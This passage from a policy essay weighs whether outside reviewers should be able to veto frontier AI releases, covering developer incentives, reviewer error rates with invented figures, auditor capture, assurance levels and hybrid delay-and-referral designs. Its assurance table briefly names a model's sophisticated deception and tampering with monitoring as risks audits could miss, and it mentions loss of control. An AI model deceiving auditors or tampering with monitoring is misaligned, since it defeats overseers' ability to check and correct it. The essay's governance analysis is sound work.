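Developers have a financial interest in releasing their models quickly. Dean Ball's *What Should Be Done* (2026) notes that they recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so every week of delay hurts them. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, meant this as an argument against slow government approval. It is also a good reason not to treat a developer as a neutral judge of its own model, although the developer has something to lose from a disaster too.

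The risk to other people matters most when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, but a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than it has, so its share is at most $1 billion. It would expect to profit from a release that earned it $2 billion. Other people also share the benefits, though, and Ball argues that broad distribution is the only way to get the economic and defensive benefits of frontier AI. A reviewer might also weigh the risks and benefits badly, because the public would blame it for a disaster it had approved but would rarely hear about the benefits it had delayed.

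Whether the harm is reversible depends on the kind of release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Nobody can recall model weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, or instructions for making a pathogen once a user has copied them. A veto over releases would also come too late for harm that happens during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

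The premise that developers will ignore advice has the least evidence. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic said it had fixed the problem in the version it released. There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer releasing a version of a model after an outside reviewer told it not to. But developers seldom ask reviewers whether to release a model, and the fixes were probably less burdensome than a long delay, so the premise is a prediction about what developers would do when advice is harder to follow.

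The argument supports giving an outside reviewer the power to stop some releases, especially irreversible ones, but it doesn't show how often the reviewer would be right.

### How often a veto would stop the wrong model

Suppose, using invented rates, that 5 of every 100 releases carry unacceptable risk. A reviewer stops 80% of those and mistakenly stops 10% of the other 95. A second reviewer then examines every stop and upholds 90% of the correct stops and 20% of the mistaken ones.

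| | Unacceptable risk | Acceptable risk | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 5 | 95 | |
| First reviewer stops | 4 | 9.5 | About 30% |
| Second reviewer upholds | 3.6 | 1.9 | About 65% |

The first reviewer is fairly accurate about any single model, but most of the releases it stops are acceptable because acceptable models far outnumber unacceptable ones. About 7% of its stops would be right if only one release in 100 were unacceptable, and 67% if 20 were.

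A veto can be worth having even if seven in ten of the reviewer's stops are wrong, depending on what each kind of error costs. If a wrong stop costs $167 million, the price of the delay in the earlier example, the 9.5 wrong stops cost about $1.6 billion. The veto is then worth having if each of the four right stops prevents more than about $400 million of expected harm. A 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage is an expected harm of $10 billion, so a veto that prevented harm on that scale would easily justify its mistakes.

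The second review prevents 7.6 wrong stops but allows the release of 0.4 more unacceptable models. This is worthwhile only if releasing an unacceptable model costs less than about $3.2 billion, or 19 times the cost of a wrong stop. If such a release costs $10 billion, the second review saves $1.3 billion in wrong stops but adds $4 billion in expected harm, even though it more than doubles the share of stops that are right. A legislature that judged reviewers by that share alone could easily choose the worse system.

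The harm from wrongly blocking a release is hard to estimate, and it includes more than the developer's lost revenue. A mistaken veto might keep a useful tool from hospitals, or from people trying to fix software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Repeated false alarms might also lead legislators to abolish the veto before a release that should be blocked.

The second reviewer in this example is useful because it makes different mistakes from the first. If both relied on the same flawed test, the second would uphold most of the wrong stops.

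Even a careful reviewer can stop a model that should be released. A rule that stopped every release with inadequate evidence would have stopped Opus 4.6, although METR agreed that its risk was very low. A reviewer working before the launch might never have learned that stopping it was a mistake.

### Immature tests

Ball's strongest objection to approving models one by one is that nobody yet knows what good AI safety looks like, and that developers can learn it only through experience with real users. He thought a government standard published in June might be irrelevant by September. Khan (2026) finds a similar problem in OpenAI's proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in a commentary with the same title. Two of the four risks OpenAI emphasises, loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development), have no accepted measurement.

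Weak tests are a serious problem for a reviewer who wants to stop a model because its risk seems too high, but they equally undermine the developer's claim that the risk is low. Somebody still has to decide, before better tests exist, whether to release the model. Other industries became subject to binding review before their science was mature. Brundage and colleagues recall that approval of medicines before sale became mandatory after a toxic drug killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that the thalidomide disaster led to further requirements.

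Sexton's proposal for tiered release would provide some of the experience Ball wants, because trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model first. Their use of it would reveal less about what criminals would do with it.

The objection is much weaker when the reviewer's finding is easy to check. A reviewer doesn't need new science to establish that a developer skipped a required test or launched with a safeguard switched off.

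### Too few reviewers, and reviewers who are too friendly

METR needed 52 days to review one section of one risk report. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, according to Sexton, who wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. According to an article in Fortune (2026), most frontier safety expertise is inside the companies, and the FRONTIER Act would turn independent verification into a field of its own.

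The effect of a shortage depends on what happens when a review isn't finished in time. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a statutory deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to review their models. With a true veto, the same shortage would delay every release, including safe ones, and the agency would soon be under great pressure to approve models it had barely examined.

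A veto also increases the incentive to influence a reviewer. Sexton warns that private verifiers could become rubber stamps because the companies they audit pay them. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly for high-stakes reviews. That is probably the best available protection against developers shopping for lenient reviewers, but it needs a reasonably large pool of evaluators. If only three organisations are qualified, each developer will soon know all of them well.

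Khan raises the possibility of using government assessors, who might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. They could still be influenced. Khan also warns that any body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which here would be a developer.

### Less careful competitors

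If only careful developers accept a veto, it delays them but not their rivals. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its commitment to reducing risks regardless of what competitors did. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that audits could put responsible developers at a disadvantage if only some developers participate.

If the law covers every developer selling in the United States, foreign companies that want American customers need approval too, which removes most of the competitive disadvantage for American developers. A foreign company could still sell elsewhere while a release was delayed in the United States, and people could download open models from abroad regardless of the law. A two-week delay is unlikely to change who leads the industry, but repeated delays of several months might.

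The veto could also favour large companies over small ones. Khan describes OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it tried to enter the frontier. High thresholds would reduce this advantage, since a company that spends billions on AI can afford a review.

Under OpenAI's June proposal, the developer would decide whether to deploy a model, regardless of what CAISI found. This fits awkwardly with OpenAI's later call for mandatory national rules. There, OpenAI wrote that if developers can't meet certain safety bars without slowing the growth of capabilities, meeting the bars should come first. It wants governments to set those bars, including for when development should stop.

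### Less candour

An embedded evaluator with no power to block a release is fairly safe to talk to. If that evaluator could stop a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the developer's lawyers would probably want to attend every interview and read every document first. Engineers might stop writing down their doubts. Anthropic showed METR a private risk report that made its public one look worse, and a company facing a veto might have shared less.

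Brundage and colleagues think that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. A veto would give these inferences force, because a developer that withheld its test results could not launch. But this works only if the reviewer knows that something is missing, and a developer could hand over its favourable test results without mentioning an unfavourable one.

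Another answer is to separate investigation from the decision to approve a release. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can only make recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Similarly, an embedded evaluator could advise the developer in confidence while a different reviewer decided whether to approve the model. But if the evaluator must report alarming findings to that reviewer, employees will be more guarded with it. If it isn't allowed to report them, the reviewer may approve a model that the evaluator knows to be dangerous.

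### Who gives the reviewer authority

A private reviewer has no democratic mandate to decide which products the public may use, and American law limits how far Congress can delegate such a decision. OpenAI argues that governments should set the rules, and that evaluation needs several sources of expertise, not "a single institutional gatekeeper". But Sexton worries that the White House could interfere with a government agency's decisions, and that agencies can take years to act. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, fears that executive intervention would be volatile, or would give national security agencies too much power without democratic oversight. He wants the government to empower third-party evaluators and secure their access to the companies.

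The US government has already stopped a release without a statutory process. Ball wrote that, after the Fable 5 directive, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also appeared to go to only a small set of American companies at the government's request, and that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission. Sexton calls a standing government veto "already the status quo". If they are right, part of the choice is between a veto with published rules and an improvised one. That is a good argument for rules, but it could equally support a law that forbids officials to block releases.

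Ball would prefer that reviewers have no veto over individual models. Instead, licensed private auditors would certify the company as a whole, and a company that lost its certificate could lose government contracts, large customers and insurance. Ball is affiliated with Fathom, which promotes such auditors. He mentions compulsory certification as another option, which would come close to a veto over the entire company. The voluntary version avoids most of the problems with private power, but it depends on customers and insurers acting on bad reviews, and there is little public evidence that they do.

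### What level of assurance would justify a veto

Auditors take less on trust at the higher AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues consider their own cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Evidence | Rough cost | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests through an interface and some internal documents, over weeks or a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Practice that differs from the documents; deliberate concealment |
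| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with internal records and interviews; the auditor repeats some of the company's tests | $1 million or more | Problems outside the areas sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models and decisions, with monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and software by several teams, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

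In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The assurance level needed for a veto depends on the finding. An auditor at AAL-1 who gets a model to write working attack code with its safeguards on has shown that the safeguards can fail, and years of access would add little to that finding. An auditor has to repeat a company's tests to find that the company misreported them, and repeating tests is part of AAL-2. A judgement that the risk from the whole company is too high seems to need AAL-3, because it depends on systems and decisions that an auditor at a lower level might never see.

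A favourable finding needs more support than an adverse one. One sample conclusion at AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The system might still be able to do so. If the law made release conditional on approval, customers would probably take such a conclusion to mean that the model was safe. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that outside assessments can complement but not replace a developer's internal safety processes. A weak approval would be especially harmful if it led a developer to relax those processes.

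None of the levels comes with an error rate, so nobody knows whether a real reviewer would do better or worse than the invented one. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A regulator could go further and run a trial in which reviewers recorded which models they would have stopped, without the power to stop any. The organisers could plant flaws in some of the models so that they knew which ones should be stopped. A year-long trial would cost much less than learning the error rate from real vetoes.

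### Who checks the reviewers

Brundage and colleagues take as a model for overseeing AI auditors the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An equivalent for AI would set standards, subject to government approval, and accredit auditors. It could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could also have a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which is the most direct way to check the quality of the original. To limit capture, its board would include many people from outside both the AI and the auditing industries.

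If auditors could veto a release, the body overseeing them would need to examine wrong vetoes as carefully as wrong approvals. A wrong approval may end in a widely reported disaster, but a wrong veto is harder to notice because nobody has used the model and the developer's complaints sound self-interested. If the overseer investigated only disasters, auditors would learn to refuse whenever they were unsure.

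Auditors would also need legal protection. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor might fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after an honest report. A company whose release was stopped would have even more reason to sue. They favour a narrow protection for auditors who follow good practice, designed so that someone remains liable for any harm.

### Between advice and a veto

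Several designs would give a reviewer more power than an adviser has, but not the final decision. The table applies them to the case of the disputed rating, in which the reviewer finds a flaw in the developer's tests two weeks before launch.

| Design | What happens in the disputed case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short automatic delay | The launch moves back by, say, 14 days, and then goes ahead | The developer can simply wait |
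| Veto limited to specified findings | The launch stops only if this flaw is on the list | The list may omit the danger that matters |
| Referral to an agency | An official decides whether to stop the launch | The agency may be slow, political or silent |
| Second opinion before release | Another reviewer checks the flaw, and the launch stops if it agrees | It uses scarce reviewers and may clear a dangerous model |

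A shorter delay reduces the cost of wrongly stopping a release. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. If a 14-day delay cost $20 million, the 9.5 wrong stops in the error example would cost $190 million, compared with $1.6 billion for the longer delay. Two weeks might be enough to repeat a test or fix a filter, but not to build a new test for deception. In that case, the developer could wait out the delay and launch with the same evidence.

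One option in Anthropic's framework would give an agency limited power. The agency could act only on four kinds of violation: missing reports or evaluations; an unqualified or conflicted evaluator; an evaluator without enough time or access; or a finding, by the developer or the evaluator, of significant catastrophic risk despite the safeguards. It could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It might also have to ask a court for any remedy, though in an emergency it could impose a temporary one that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

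This list would not stop the launch in the disputed case. The reviewer was qualified, read the full report and had enough time. It found that the evidence was inadequate, not that the risk was significant. Legislators could add a fifth violation for a required test that can't detect the behaviour it targets. That violation would be narrower than "inadequate evidence", and a second reviewer could check it. Anthropic's proposed remedies also apply mostly after a release. The agency could fine the developer or bar it from deploying further models until it corrected the violation. It could restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases.

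Referral answers the objection about authority because a public official makes the decision. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach for imminent catastrophic risks. But a referral without an automatic delay may be useless, since the model could be released before the official has reviewed the case.

The designs work better in combination. A finding on a published list could trigger a 14-day delay, during which a randomly assigned second reviewer would repeat the relevant work. If the second reviewer agreed, the case would go to an agency, and the delay would continue until the agency decided, up to a fixed limit. With the invented rates, 13.5 of every 100 releases would face a delay. Of those, 8 would go ahead after the second review and 5.5 would reach the agency, which is few enough for even a small agency to give them proper attention.

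On average, 0.4 of the 8 releases that went ahead would carry unacceptable risk. That may be tolerable for a model the developer can switch off the next day. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the harm from a bad release could easily exceed 19 times the harm from a wrong stop, and sending the case to the agency would be safer even when the second reviewer disagrees with the first.
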